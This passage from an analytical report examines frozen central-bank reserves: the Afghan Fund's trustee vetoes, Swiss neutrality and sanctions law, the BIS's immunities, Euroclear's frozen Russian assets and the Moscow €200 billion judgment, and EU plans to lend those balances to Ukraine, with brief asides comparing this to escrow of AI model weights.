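It is also unclear what would satisfy the American conditions. In September 2022 the US Treasury wrote to the central bank's supreme council asking for the financial controls that had existed before August 2021. An assessment funded by the US Agency for International Development and completed in March 2023 found that the bank still functioned as a central bank. It had kept most of its staff and appeared to follow the old regulations, but enforced money-laundering rules poorly. In September 2023 the Treasury said that the bank had met none of the conditions.

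SIGAR asked how a central bank could be independent when the Taliban's leader issues decrees that bind the whole government, and whether replacing the bank's governor and deputy governor would help. The Treasury repeated its published criteria without elaborating. SIGAR suggested that Congress require more detailed criteria, since otherwise it would be hard to tell when the bank had met them.

The veto also protects the money from the United States. In January 2025 the watchdog's acting head wrote in SIGAR's *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2025) that Congress and the administration "may want to examine returning these funds" to American custody and control. The American trustee cannot arrange that alone. Ahady and Mehrabi could vote against a return, and the State Department has said that they would not necessarily lose their seats if it withdrew their certification. But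 the Swiss vote is probably the more dependable obstacle, because both men are based in the United States, where the government has more ways to pressure them.

### Switzerland's promises to the Fund

On 1 February 2024 the Swiss government gave the Fund legal protections that few depositors have. The Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse et le «Fund* (2024) makes the Fund's property inviolable wherever it is. The Fund is immune from Swiss courts and from enforcement of judgments, with narrow exceptions for matters such as traffic accidents and claims on employees' salaries. It may hold money, gold and securities and transfer them abroad freely. If the Fund and the Swiss government disagree over the agreement, either can go to a panel of three arbitrators.

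The agreement also contains two reservations. First, nothing in it may prejudice Switzerland's international obligations, which include UN sanctions. SIGAR reported in January 2024 that the three most senior officials at Da Afghanistan Bank were Taliban leaders under UN sanctions, so Switzerland might have to object even if all four trustees wanted to return the money. Second, the Swiss government keeps the power to take any measure necessary for Swiss security. It must then contact the Fund as soon as circumstances permit to agree on how to protect the Fund's interests.

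Either side can end the agreement, but only with long notice. If the Swiss government gave notice in December 2026, the protections would last until the end of 2028. A central bank with assets in New York is in a much weaker position, because a freeze there takes effect immediately. But the Swiss agreement is with the Fund, and Da Afghanistan Bank is not a party to it.

Several actors could still stop a payment from Geneva to the central bank in Kabul:

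| Who | How |
|---|---|
| Ahady or Mehrabi | Voting against it |
| The US government | Its trustee's vote, or sanctions on banks that handle the payment |
| The Swiss government | Its trustee's vote, UN sanctions or its reserved security powers |
| The BIS | The review it carries out before paying |

The United States would keep its power over intermediary banks even if it gave up its seat. The Fund's assets began as dollars, and large dollar payments normally pass through the American banking system, as Bankers Trust argued in the Libyan case.

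### What the Fund has paid out

The Fund has announced no payment for the benefit of Afghans. It has spent a small part of its interest on running costs and let the rest of the money grow, in line with the trustees' early decision to invest it prudently. Its assets reached $4.11 billion on 31 December 2025, about $170 million more than a year earlier (Afghan Fund, 2026).

The trustees came closest to spending the Fund's money when they considered paying Afghanistan's overdue debts to development banks. The Swiss trustee at the time, Alexandra Baumann, reportedly favoured paying the World Bank, which Afghanistan owed about $5 million in early 2023, so that the country could qualify for more aid. Mehrabi told SIGAR that he was "not excited" by the idea, because he thought the finance ministry should pay. In June 2023 the board agreed in principle that the Fund could cover such debts, but Afghanistan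 cleared its World Bank arrears that November without the Fund's help. The debt was about 0.14 per cent of the original $3.5 billion, and none of the money would have gone to the Taliban, so fear of diversion alone does not easily explain why the Fund did not pay.

The US Treasury gave another reason for the delay, saying the Fund would pay nothing until it had a compliance programme to screen recipients. SIGAR questioned why a direct payment to a development bank needed such elaborate checks. On 16 June 2026 the board, meeting in Washington, approved a disbursement policy and a conflict-of-interest policy, the last two parts of its internal controls. The trustees still need to agree on a payment.

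The Afghan Fund's board also meets rarely. In June 2025 it planned to meet again that autumn, according to the Afghan Fund (2025), but it did not meet until a year later, in Washington. It then planned another meeting for autumn 2026. In July 2025 SIGAR's *Report to the United States Congress* (2025) criticized the board for publishing no minutes since January 2024. By then, Congress had required SIGAR to close at the end of January 2026.

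Ahady told SIGAR in 2023 that the board had been less active than he expected but had still preserved the assets for the central bank and the Afghan people. He has a point, since the victims' lawsuits still threaten the half that stayed in New York. But Da Afghanistan Bank cannot use the money in either Switzerland or New York in a crisis.

Baumann told Swissinfo in 2022 that Switzerland had no particular interest in the Fund except to help the population. Even if that is true, Switzerland has only one of the four votes and cannot make the other trustees agree to a payment.

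### Why neutrality did not rule out sanctions

Switzerland distinguishes between the law of neutrality and neutrality policy. The law consists of a few duties, mainly set out in the Hague Conventions of 1907. A neutral state must not join a war between other states, supply either side with troops or weapons from its own stocks, or let either side use its territory. If it restricts private arms exports to one side, it must apply the same restrictions to the other. The rules do not require it to keep servicing a belligerent's bank accounts.

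Neutrality policy covers what a neutral state does beyond its legal duties so that others will trust it to stay neutral. The government can change this policy when circumstances change. That explains how Switzerland could freeze Russian money in 2022 while refusing to let Germany pass Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine.

The Embargo Act of 2002 allows the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, to enforce sanctions that the UN, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or Switzerland's most important trading partners have adopted. The sanctions must serve to secure respect for international law. Switzerland has to carry out binding UN sanctions, but it may adopt a trading partner's sanctions in full, in part or not at all. Once the government issues a sanctions ordinance, Swiss custodians must comply with it, just as American custodians must comply with US sanctions. Wilful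 violations can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years in serious cases.

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Federal Council did not adopt the EU's sanctions and only tried to prevent people from using Switzerland to evade them. It started with a similar approach when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, but adopted the EU's sanctions four days later. Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative* describes a brief hesitation that ended under international pressure.

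The government's explanation was that such an attack on a sovereign European country had changed the situation. Ignazio Cassis, then the Swiss president, argued that playing into an aggressor's hands was not neutral. The Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative*, a government page for voters, likewise presents sanctions as compatible with neutrality and as a way to support the international order after a breach of international law.

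In March 2022 Switzerland followed the EU in banning transactions involving the reserves and assets of Russia's central bank. The Swiss economic affairs office valued the affected assets at 7.4 billion francs in May 2023. In August 2022 Russia refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying Switzerland was no longer neutral.

### The vote of September 2026

Some Swiss politicians also thought the government had gone too far. The campaign group Pro Suisse and members of the right-wing Swiss People's Party launched a popular initiative to write a stricter form of neutrality into the constitution. It would have forbidden sanctions against belligerent states, except for UN sanctions and measures to stop the evasion of other countries' sanctions. It would also have barred Switzerland from cooperating with military alliances unless it was under attack or about to be attacked.

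On 27 September 2026, 70.1 per cent of voters and every canton rejected the neutrality initiative (Le News, *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security*, 2026). Cassis, by then foreign minister, said this was not a vote against neutrality and that the government could keep deciding on sanctions case by case (Xinhua, *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality*, 2026).

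A yes vote would have made Switzerland a safer place for some depositors. The government would probably have had to lift its freeze on the Russian central bank's assets, because the UN had not ordered it. The ban would not have protected Libya in 2011, because the Security Council imposed that freeze. It also would not have protected a state that was not at war, since it applied only to sanctions on belligerents. Under the exception for evasion, Switzerland could still have stopped a sanctioned state from moving its money there from the EU.

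The Federal Council can refuse to adopt EU sanctions, but the constitution does not require it to, so a depositor depends on the council's judgment at the time of a crisis.

### The Bank for International Settlements and its members

A state that doesn't trust the Swiss government can deposit its money with an institution that Swiss authorities have promised to leave alone, such as the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The BIS belongs to 63 central banks, and the treaty and charter that created it in 1930 protect its deposits from seizure, confiscation and similar measures in both war and peace. A 1987 agreement with Switzerland adds that nobody may attach or freeze those deposits by legal process without the BIS's consent.

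These immunities have protected deposits from creditors. Argentina's central bank kept a large part of its reserves at the BIS while investment funds were trying to collect on the country's unpaid bonds. The funds tried to get the money through the Swiss courts, but in 2010 Switzerland's highest court upheld the BIS's immunity.

The immunities of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) did not help Russia's central bank, which was a member and shareholder. In March 2022 the BIS said that it would follow sanctions where they applied and would not let anyone use it to circumvent them. It then suspended the Russian central bank from all its services and meetings, so no government had to seize anything from the BIS or override its immunities.

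The membership of the BIS's board makes this less surprising. The central banks of Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the United States have permanent seats, and most of the elected directors in 2022 also came from places that had joined the sanctions. The BIS also invests in dollars and euros through markets where other banks must obey American and European law. It could hardly have paid Russia large sums in either currency without those banks' cooperation.

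The difference between the two kinds of protection predates the sanctions on Russia. In March 1939, after German troops occupied Prague, Czechoslovak central bank officials acting under duress ordered the BIS to transfer about 23 tonnes of Czechoslovak gold at the Bank of England to an account of Germany's central bank. The BIS carried out the order. The British government later said its lawyers had advised that the BIS's immunities, which protected the gold from the host government, also prevented that government from stopping the transfer.

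The BIS behaved differently in 1940, when the Soviet Union occupied Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The three countries' central banks ordered the BIS to transfer their gold to the Soviet state bank, but it refused and kept the gold until 1992, when the countries were independent again. The BIS had similar immunities in both cases, but its own decision protected the depositor only in the second.

If an international body with immunities held AI model weights in escrow, its voting rules would matter as much as its treaty. A state that had cut off access to a model could block the release of the weights if it or its allies controlled the board, even without an order from the host government. The Afghan Fund has the same weakness, because one American vote can stop a payment.

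### How much Swiss neutrality is still worth

One view is that Switzerland's neutrality became worthless to foreign depositors in February 2022, when the government abandoned its earlier approach to Russian sanctions within four days. No court stopped the government, and voters later declined to restrict it. Russia ended up in the same position as if it had kept its money in the EU.

Defenders of Swiss policy reply that Switzerland only joins sanctions that have broad international support. The Embargo Act partly supports this, because the government can use it to freeze a central bank's assets only after the UN or another qualifying body or partner has adopted sanctions. Switzerland has also sometimes refused to follow the EU, as in its 2014 decision. In 2012, it adopted other EU sanctions but did not sanction Iran's central bank, citing the bank's importance to the Iranian economy.

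Switzerland can join a freeze without broad international support. Under the Act, it is enough that an important trading partner has imposed sanctions, and the EU is by far Switzerland's largest. In March 2022, 141 states voted in the UN General Assembly to deplore the invasion of Ukraine, but most of them imposed no sanctions on Russia. The United States, the EU and a fairly small group of allies froze Russia's reserves. A state in conflict with that group should expect Switzerland to join a freeze, even if most of the world stays out.

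Swiss custody is more useful to a state that mainly fears private creditors or a freeze by the United States alone. Switzerland has generally not adopted sanctions that only the United States imposes. Such a state would do better to hold francs, or gold in a Swiss vault, than dollars, because the United States could still block dollar payments passing through its banks. It would also have to deposit the assets in its own name and keep control of the account. Afghanistan's reserves reached Switzerland only after the United States had frozen them, chosen who could move them and secured a veto over how they would be spent.

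## Russia's reserves at Euroclear: the freeze and Moscow's retaliation

Euroclear, in Brussels, has obeyed the EU's freeze on the assets of Russia's central bank since February 2022. It held more than 20 times the roughly 7.4 billion francs of the bank's assets that Switzerland froze. In May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay the central bank about €200 billion in damages for complying with the freeze.

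### What Euroclear does and who owns it

Euroclear Bank is a central securities depository for investors from many countries. The New York bank Morgan Guaranty founded the business in Brussels in 1968 to settle trades in eurobonds, which companies and governments sell to investors abroad, often in dollars. Before then, buyers and sellers sent each other paper certificates. If both have accounts at Euroclear, it can move the bond from the seller's account to the buyer's and the payment in the opposite direction. Only Clearstream in Luxembourg does the same international business on a similar scale. The Euroclear group also owns the national depositories of Belgium, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The group held more than €45 trillion in custody in mid-2026, according to Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026).

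Hardly any of that €45 trillion appears on Euroclear Bank's balance sheet, because the securities belong to its clients. Clients' cash does appear there, but clients normally keep little cash at Euroclear because they need it there only to settle trades.

Euroclear once belonged to the banks that used it, but many of the shares have since passed to investors and state funds. The Belgian state owns about 13 per cent and the French public investor Caisse des Dépôts about 11 per cent. No government has a majority, but Belgium is in an unusual position because it owns part of the custodian, taxes its profits and supervises it through the National Bank of Belgium.

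### Why Russia's reserves were there

Russia's central bank had been cutting its dollar holdings since 2018, when the United States imposed sanctions on several large Russian companies. By the start of 2022 it had about a third of its reserves in euros and about 11 per cent in dollars. It held much of the euro portion in government bonds, which need a depository. Euroclear could hold bonds from many countries in a single account and made them easy to sell or borrow against.

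Since 2008, Belgium's Judicial Code has protected foreign central banks' assets, including their currency reserves, from attachment by creditors. But the provision begins with an exception for binding international and supranational rules, which include EU regulations, so it did not protect Russia's central bank from the EU's freeze.

### The decision of February 2022

On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Commission and the leaders of France, Germany, Italy, Britain, Canada and the United States announced that they would stop Russia's central bank from using its reserves to soften the effect of other sanctions. The EU, the United States and Britain imposed their bans on Monday 28 February, so the central bank had only a weekend's warning, when markets were closed.

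Article 5a of Regulation 833/2014, which the EU first adopted after Russia annexed Crimea, forbids transactions related to managing the reserves or assets of Russia's central bank, including transactions with anyone acting on its behalf. National authorities may allow an exception if financial stability in the EU requires it. The ban has the same effect as an asset freeze, although the EU did not add the central bank to its list of people and companies subject to one.

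An EU regulation binds companies directly, so Euroclear did not have to wait for a Belgian law, as it would have with a UN resolution. Belgium also could not lift the ban on its own. The role of host government is split here between the EU, which makes the rules, and Belgium, which supervises Euroclear and grants any licences.

The freeze cut Russia off from about $300 billion. On 28 February its central bank raised its main interest rate from 9.5 to 20 per cent and restricted transfers of money abroad. But Russia still earned foreign currency from oil and gas, and it had gold at home and reserves in Chinese yuan. It therefore avoided a banking collapse like the one Afghanistan had suffered a few months earlier.

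For almost four years, Russia could hope that Hungary or Slovakia would end the freeze, because the sanctions expired every six months unless all the member states agreed to renew them. On 12 December 2025 the EU froze the assets indefinitely under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. This article covers measures for difficult economic situations and requires only a qualified majority, so a single government can no longer end the freeze.

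*The Ukraine Reparations Loan* (Tordoir and Paduano, 2025) calls this use of Article 122 novel but apparently robust. The European Commission had argued that returning the money would help Russia continue the war, and that the war was damaging Europe's economy. EU judges have traditionally given the institutions wide discretion in emergencies. But the EU had treated the same freeze as foreign policy since 2022 and changed its legal basis to avoid a veto, which weakens the argument. Russia's central bank challenged the regulation in the EU's General Court on 27 February 2026. If the bank wins, the original ban will still apply as long as all member states keep renewing it.

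### How the bonds turned into cash

Suppose Russia's central bank had a French government bond at Euroclear that paid €1 million in interest each year and was due to repay €100 million in 2024. Before the freeze, the central bank could have told Euroclear to reinvest the repayment in another bond or send it to a bank elsewhere. Now Euroclear can't follow either instruction. It receives the interest and repayment from France, credits them to the central bank's account and keeps them there.

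The repayment also changes what Euroclear owes. The bond belonged to the central bank and stayed off Euroclear Bank's balance sheet, but the €100 million in cash is a debt Euroclear Bank owes the central bank. As more bonds matured, the balance sheet grew, even though Russia deposited nothing new. Euroclear's *Results for the year ending 31 December 2025* (2026) put the Russian assets on the balance sheet at €195 billion. Nine months later the figure was €204 billion, according to Interfax's *Доходы Euroclear от замороженных активов РФ за девять месяцев сократились на 6%* (2026), which reports the company's latest results.

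| End of | Sanctioned Russian assets | Whole balance sheet | Russian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | €195 billion | €222 billion | 88% |
| March 2026 | €200 billion | €237 billion | 84% |
| June 2026 | €202 billion | €241 billion | 84% |
| September 2026 | €204 billion | €244 billion | 84% |

Not all of this belongs to the central bank, which valued its blocked assets at €181.5 billion when it sued Euroclear in December 2025. Most of the rest probably belongs to Russian banks, companies and individuals whose assets the EU has also frozen.

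Euroclear reinvests the cash at as little risk as possible, largely by depositing it with central banks. This earned €821 million in 2022, €4.4 billion in 2023, €6.9 billion in 2024 and €5 billion in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 it earned €3.6 billion, 6 per cent less than a year earlier, because interest rates had fallen. In total, Euroclear has earned almost €21 billion on the Russian assets since the invasion.

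The central bank cannot spend any of that income. Belgium taxes it, most of the profit made since February 2024 goes to Ukraine through an EU levy, and Euroclear keeps the remainder as a buffer against losses. It is less clear why the Russian total is still growing when almost all the bonds have matured. Euroclear mentions interest and repayments on the bonds in its results, while Belga's *Frozen Russian assets at Euroclear pass 200 bn euro mark* (2026) reports that part of the investment income goes back into the blocked account.

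### A profitable freeze and a thin layer of capital

So far Euroclear has earned far more from the freeze than it has lost. In the first nine months of 2026, the sanctions and Russia's countermeasures cost Euroclear €27 million in lost business and €233 million in direct expenses, including €162 million set aside for lawsuits in Russia.

Euroclear's capital is small compared with what it owes Russia. In mid-2026 it had about €9.2 billion of core capital, roughly 55 per cent of its risk-weighted assets and far above what regulators require. The Russian balances add only about €7.4 billion to the risk-weighted total, mainly because deposits with central banks count as very safe. But the ratio was not designed for a court or government forcing Euroclear to pay out €200 billion, about 22 times its core capital, with no way to recover it.

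Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, told the Belgian newspaper Le Soir in November 2026 that no amount of capital would let Euroclear withstand a unilateral confiscation or forced transfer of the Russian assets, according to Kommersant's *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы* (2026). If the EU took the cash without cancelling Euroclear's debt to Russia's central bank, Euroclear would still owe the money. Its shareholders would have to help first, and since one of them is the Belgian state, Belgian taxpayers could bear some of the cost.

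In July 2026 the rating agency Fitch kept Euroclear at AA, a high rating, and called the legal and liquidity risks from the Russian assets remote over the next 12 to 18 months. This is compatible with Urbain's warning, because the loss Urbain described would be ruinous but is unlikely to happen soon.

### Seizures in Moscow

Euroclear was vulnerable to retaliation because it also held Russian securities for foreign investors, through an account at Russia's central securities depository, the National Settlement Depository (NSD) in Moscow. For example, a Dutch pension fund might own Russian government bonds through Euroclear, which would hold them through the NSD. Russian investors likewise owned foreign bonds through the NSD's account at Euroclear.

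Both sides closed the link in 2022. Russia blocked payments to investors from countries it considered unfriendly and diverted their interest and dividends into restricted rouble accounts. In June the EU sanctioned the NSD, freezing the foreign securities that Russians owned through it. Many of these Russians were ordinary savers whom the EU had not sanctioned individually.

Russian investors and banks then sued Euroclear in Russian courts. According to Euroclear, they sought roubles equal in value to their blocked assets in Brussels and enforced the judgments against property in Russia. For example, if a Russian broker had €10 million frozen at Euroclear, a court could order Euroclear to pay the same amount in roubles, and bailiffs could take it from Euroclear's account at the NSD. If that money was interest due to the Dutch pension fund, the fund would bear the loss, although it had no dispute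 with the broker.

Euroclear defended these cases but said it would probably lose them, because Russia does not recognise the sanctions and regards them as contrary to its public order. In 2025 Euroclear set aside €342 million for the risks it faced. Its clients still had roughly €16 billion in Russia at the end of that year.

An institution that held AI model weights in escrow could face similar retaliation in any country where it had staff or held customers' property, even if the weights were safe elsewhere.

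### The central bank's lawsuit

On 12 December 2025, the day the EU made the freeze indefinite, Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in the Moscow Arbitration Court, a state commercial court despite its name. EU leaders were about to discuss lending the balances to Ukraine. Russian officials had spoken of legal action since 2022, so the timing suggests that the central bank wanted to deter the EU from going further as well as to get money.

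The claim was for €200.1 billion, or 18.2 trillion roubles, according to Interfax's *Court upholds Central Bank of Russia's claim for 200 bln euros* (2026). It consisted of €181.5 billion for the full value of the blocked assets, which the central bank still owned, and €18.6 billion for the income it could have earned on them.

Euroclear argued that it had followed EU law and that the Russian courts had no jurisdiction. In January 2026 the Moscow court refused to dismiss the case. It heard the case in private, citing commercial confidentiality, although Euroclear objected (Interfax, *Court rejects Euroclear's motion to dismiss Russian Central Bank's claim without consideration*, 2026). On 15 May, under a different judge, the court awarded the central bank everything it had asked for. Sergei Savelyev, one of Euroclear's lawyers, said the court had clearly violated the company's right to a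 fair trial, but he could not explain how because the proceedings were secret.

A Russian judgment normally takes effect only after the losing side has had a chance to appeal. But on 26 May the court granted the central bank's request to enforce this one immediately, according to Interfax's *Euroclear appeals immediate enforcement of ruling in CBR lawsuit* (2026). An appeal court upheld that order in June, according to court records cited in Vedomosti's *Суд отклонил жалобу Euroclear на взыскание 200 млрд евро в пользу ЦБ* (2026). The appeal court rejected Euroclear's main appeal on 16 July. The next court up, the Arbitration Court of the Moscow District, also ruled against Euroclear on 22 October (Vedomosti, *Суд отклонил жалобу Euroclear Bank на взыскание 200 млрд евро убытков*, 2026).

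The case resembles the Libyan bank's suit against Bankers Trust, except that local law allowed payment in London in 1986 and forbade it in Brussels in 2026. An English court following Mr Justice Staughton's reasoning would therefore probably have accepted Euroclear's defence.

Euroclear also cannot end the dispute by paying. It does not have €200 billion of its own, and EU law forbids it from using the frozen cash or satisfying the claim in any other way. Even if it could pay the damages, a Belgian court might hold that it still owed the central bank the deposit. Clearstream faced the same risk of paying twice when American and Luxembourg courts gave it conflicting orders about Iranian money.

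### Where the award could be enforced

Within Russia, the central bank can try to collect from the assets Euroclear holds at the NSD. Most of these belong to Euroclear's clients, and taking all of them would cover less than a tenth of the award.

The central bank could also look for Euroclear's assets in countries on good terms with Russia. Reuters' *Moscow court rejects Euroclear appeal in frozen assets case, state media reports* names China, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan as possibilities. The bank would first have to persuade a local court to recognise the Russian judgment. Russia has treaties with China and Kazakhstan under which each country's courts recognise the other's civil judgments, though they may refuse on grounds such as public policy. Hong Kong, where Euroclear has a branch, has its own courts, which under the common law would ask whether Euroclear had been present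 in Russia or had accepted the Moscow court's authority. Euroclear insists it never accepted that authority, an argument that could matter in Hong Kong even though it made no difference in Moscow.

The central bank would then have to find property that a court could treat as Euroclear's own. Euroclear probably has little of its own in these countries, but a local depository or bank may hold securities in Euroclear's name for clients further along the custody chain. The central bank could argue that anything in Euroclear's name is available to pay Euroclear's debts. Euroclear would reply that the securities belong to its clients, some of whom may be Chinese or Emirati investors. Their governments might be reluctant to let Russia collect at these clients' expense, and a seizure could make other foreign investors wary of holding securities there.

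A Moscow court cannot recover the assets in Brussels, and Tordoir and Paduano argue that Russia's choice of that court shows how weak its case is. But they overlook two risks. Russian bailiffs can take Euroclear clients' property in Moscow without any help from abroad, and courts in other countries could enforce the award. The second risk may be small, but a court that seized assets worth even 5 per cent of the award would take about €10 billion, more than Euroclear's core capital. Clients would bear much of the loss at first, then ask Euroclear to compensate them.

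### How EU law protects Euroclear

Since 2014, Regulation 833/2014 has barred companies in the EU from satisfying Russian claims over contracts affected by the sanctions. Article 248 of Russia's commercial procedure code gives Russian courts exclusive jurisdiction over many disputes involving sanctions. In December 2024 the EU barred courts in its member states from recognising or enforcing judgments based on that article or similar Russian laws. Russia's central bank therefore cannot use its award to collect from Euroclear in Paris or Amsterdam, where the group has large businesses.

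These rules do not bind courts in Kazakhstan or China. In June 2026 Euroclear sued Russia's central bank in a Belgian civil court to block enforcement of the Moscow judgment. An order from that court would have no direct force outside the EU, but the central bank has reason to take it seriously because most of its frozen assets are in Belgium.

Since June 2024, EU companies have also been able to sue in their own courts for losses caused by such claims in foreign courts, including legal costs, if they have no effective remedy abroad. If the central bank collected €5 billion from Euroclear in Kazakhstan, Euroclear could try to recover that amount in Belgium. It might then ask to be paid from the frozen reserves, but it would have to overcome the immunity Belgian law gives central banks and get permission to use the money. No company has tested the rule against reserves on this scale.

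An EU sanctions package in December 2024 let national authorities release frozen cash so that a depository can meet its obligations to clients whose assets Russia has seized. It also specified that depositories owe Russia's central bank no interest beyond what their contracts require. Russians who won lawsuits in Moscow had been paid in roubles at the expense of Euroclear's clients. In 2025 Belgium authorised Euroclear to pay clients about €3 billion, in euros, for the cash they had lost there. The money came from frozen cash in Brussels that belonged to sanctioned Russian investors, not to the central bank. Those investors were not necessarily the ones who had sued.

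Belgium also worried that Russia might sue it under a 1989 investment treaty between the Soviet Union, Belgium and Luxembourg. Prime Minister Bart De Wever raised this risk when he demanded guarantees from other EU governments in 2025. Tordoir and Paduano consider such a suit unlikely because Russia has rejected the authority of international arbitrators in recent cases. But Russia and its companies were defendants in those cases, and Russia might still use arbitration to claim money. In July 2025 the EU reduced the risk within its borders by barring its courts from enforcing investment treaty awards over the sanctions. Belgian state property outside the EU could still be exposed to an award, just as Euroclear's property is to the Moscow judgment.

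## European attempts to use the Euroclear balances, 2024 to 2026

Russia's central bank could not use its money at Euroclear after February 2022, but Euroclear earned billions of euros on it. In 2024 the EU began taking most of those earnings for Ukraine. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then tried to lend Ukraine the money itself. Belgium and Euroclear resisted, and in December 2025 EU leaders decided to borrow €90 billion from investors instead. Several governments reopened the question of using the Russian money in September 2026.

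Estimates of the amount at stake vary with the date and whose assets they include. European politicians have usually cited €185 billion of central bank assets at Euroclear and €210 billion across the EU.

### The levy on Euroclear's profits

Belgium took the first step in 2023 by promising Ukraine the corporation tax that Euroclear paid on these earnings, as Balliauw recounts in *The Euroclear Saga* (2026). In May 2024, after long negotiations with Euroclear, the EU added a levy on the profit itself. Euroclear may keep 0.3 per cent of the profit for its costs. It may also hold back a tenth to cover possible losses from Russian lawsuits, but it must pass on whatever it does not need.

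Suppose Euroclear makes a pre-tax profit of €100 million on the Russian cash. Belgium takes 25 per cent, or €25 million, in corporation tax. Of the remaining €75 million, Euroclear keeps about €0.2 million for its costs and €7.5 million as a buffer, and the EU receives about €67 million.

The EU argued that Euroclear's contracts did not entitle Russia's central bank to interest on its cash, so the earnings were Euroclear's own profit. The central bank disagrees, and the award it won in Moscow included lost income.

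Euroclear could accept the levy because the levy took none of the cash. If the freeze had ended the next day, Euroclear could still have paid the central bank in full.

### The G7 loans

The levy brings in only a few billion euros a year, and Ukraine needed more money sooner. In June 2024 the G7 leaders agreed to lend Ukraine about $50 billion (€45 billion). The United States lent $20 billion, the EU €18.1 billion, and Britain, Canada and Japan the rest. The lenders expect to get their money back from the levy, not from Ukraine's budget.

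If Euroclear earned €5 billion every year, as it did in 2025, the levy would yield about €3.4 billion a year. Repaying €45 billion would take more than 13 years, even without interest. The lenders therefore need the freeze to last well into the 2030s, unless Russia pays reparations first. Governments that froze the money because of the war now also have a financial reason to keep it frozen.

The loans made the six-monthly renewal of EU sanctions riskier, because a single member state could now cut off the repayments. The United States asked the EU to renew the freeze for longer periods. Hungary held up the change, and the United States lent the money anyway.

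### How the reparations loan would have worked

American aid dried up in 2025, and Ukraine had only enough money to last until the following spring. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, proposed a "reparations loan" based on the frozen Russian assets. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, had told Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, in August that he opposed using the assets, but a few weeks later he called for an interest-free loan of €140 billion. A Belgian diplomat told Balliauw that Merz seemed afraid of asking German taxpayers for more.

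The €140 billion was what would remain of Euroclear's €185 billion after the EU had paid off the G7 loans. Those loans had to go first, because Euroclear would earn nothing on an interest-free loan and the levy would dry up. In simplified form, the plan had four steps:

1. Euroclear gives the EU €185 billion in cash and receives EU debt for the same amount, which pays no interest.
2. The EU uses €45 billion to pay off the G7 loans and lends €140 billion to Ukraine.
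3. If Russia pays reparations, Ukraine repays the EU.
4. The EU repays Euroclear, which can then pay Russia's central bank.

| | What Euroclear holds | What Euroclear owes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loan | €185 billion in cash, mostly deposited with central banks | €185 billion to Russia's central bank |
| After the loan | €185 billion in EU debt | €185 billion to Russia's central bank |

About €9 billion of the €185 billion was not yet available because it was still in securities that would mature in 2026 and 2027, according to Semafor's *Euroclear CEO*.

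Because Russia's claim on Euroclear would not change, von der Leyen could promise that the assets would stay untouched. Euroclear would also stay solvent on paper, since it would hold EU debt equal to what it owed, but it would no longer have the cash.

If the freeze ended after two years and Russia had paid no reparations, Russia's central bank could demand its €185 billion immediately. Ukraine would not yet owe any repayment, so the EU would have to find the money, and Euroclear could fail if the EU paid even a few days late.

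Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels, supported the loan but saw this problem. It wanted guarantees from the member states, which national parliaments would probably have to approve. It also wanted a law to keep the assets frozen for the life of the loan, because Euroclear might otherwise have to borrow the missing money at a loss.

### Who resisted

De Wever set up a task force to stop the plan and find another way to pay for Ukraine's defence, and Euroclear took part. In November 2025 Urbain, Euroclear's chief executive, wrote to von der Leyen and António Costa, who chairs the EU leaders' summits. She warned them about the risks, including Russian retaliation, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Euroclear cites fear of Putin retaliation to justify blocking Russian asset seizure* (2025).

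Urbain also told the French newspaper Le Monde that she could not rule out suing the EU, as The Brussels Times' *Russian assets in Belgium* reports. On Belgian radio she called the plan unrealistic and said it might amount to confiscation, according to Belga's *Euroclear boss warns EU over plan for Russian assets*.

Euroclear had almost no formal way to resist an EU regulation except a lawsuit. Its influence came mainly from the damage European markets would suffer if it failed.

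Belgium had a vote on how the EU used the balances, and its prime minister, Bart De Wever, set out his conditions at a summit in Copenhagen on 1 October 2025. He compared the balances to a goose that lays golden eggs, saying the EU could collect the earnings every year or eat the goose once. If the EU insisted on using the balances themselves, he wanted the other governments to share any losses without limit, for as long as Russia could bring claims. He also wanted other countries to use the roughly €80 billion of Russian assets they held. Setser likewise favoured a scheme that drew on all the frozen assets, not only those at Euroclear.

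Belgium had some reason to fear being sued. Sanctioned Russian investors had begun to invoke Belgium's 1989 investment treaty with the Soviet Union, and the Belgian press reported several notices of dispute, according to *Sanctions 2026* (Ostrovskis, Cauvin and colleagues, 2026). Known investor claims against all states over the Russia sanctions totalled about $62 billion. The Commission responded that such treaties conflict with EU law and that member states should end them. Ending its treaty would not have helped Belgium quickly, because investment treaties often protect existing investments for years after they end.

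Commission officials suspected that Belgium wanted to keep the tax on Euroclear's earnings. When a senior official made that accusation on 7 November, the Belgian delegation walked out. The accusation was weak, because Belgium had promised all of that tax to Ukraine. But without the tax, the Belgian government would probably have had to fund the same aid from elsewhere in its budget.

The European Central Bank (ECB) was another obstacle. De Wever wanted the other member states to be able to reimburse Euroclear within 24 hours, which few governments could do with sums of this size. The ECB could have provided the cash while they raised it, but it declined. The EU treaties forbid it to finance governments. Its president, Christine Lagarde, had also privately advised EU leaders to act together with other Western countries so that investors would not single out the euro area, according to Liboreiro,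 in *Could an EU custodian break the long deadlock on the Russian assets?*

### Regulation 2025/2600

On 12 December 2025, six days before the decisive summit, a qualified majority of member states made the freeze indefinite under Article 122. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* prohibits any direct or indirect transfer of the central bank's assets or reserves. Custodians must manage the accumulated cash separately. As under the earlier sanctions, nobody in the EU may satisfy the central bank's claims arising from the ban or enforce judgments it wins in foreign courts. The Commission must review the measures by 31 December 2026 and every year after that.

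The ban is supposed to end when three conditions are met:

- Russia has stopped its war against Ukraine.
- Russia has paid enough reparations for Ukraine to rebuild without harming the EU's economy or finances.
- Russia's conduct no longer poses a serious risk to the economies of the EU and its members.

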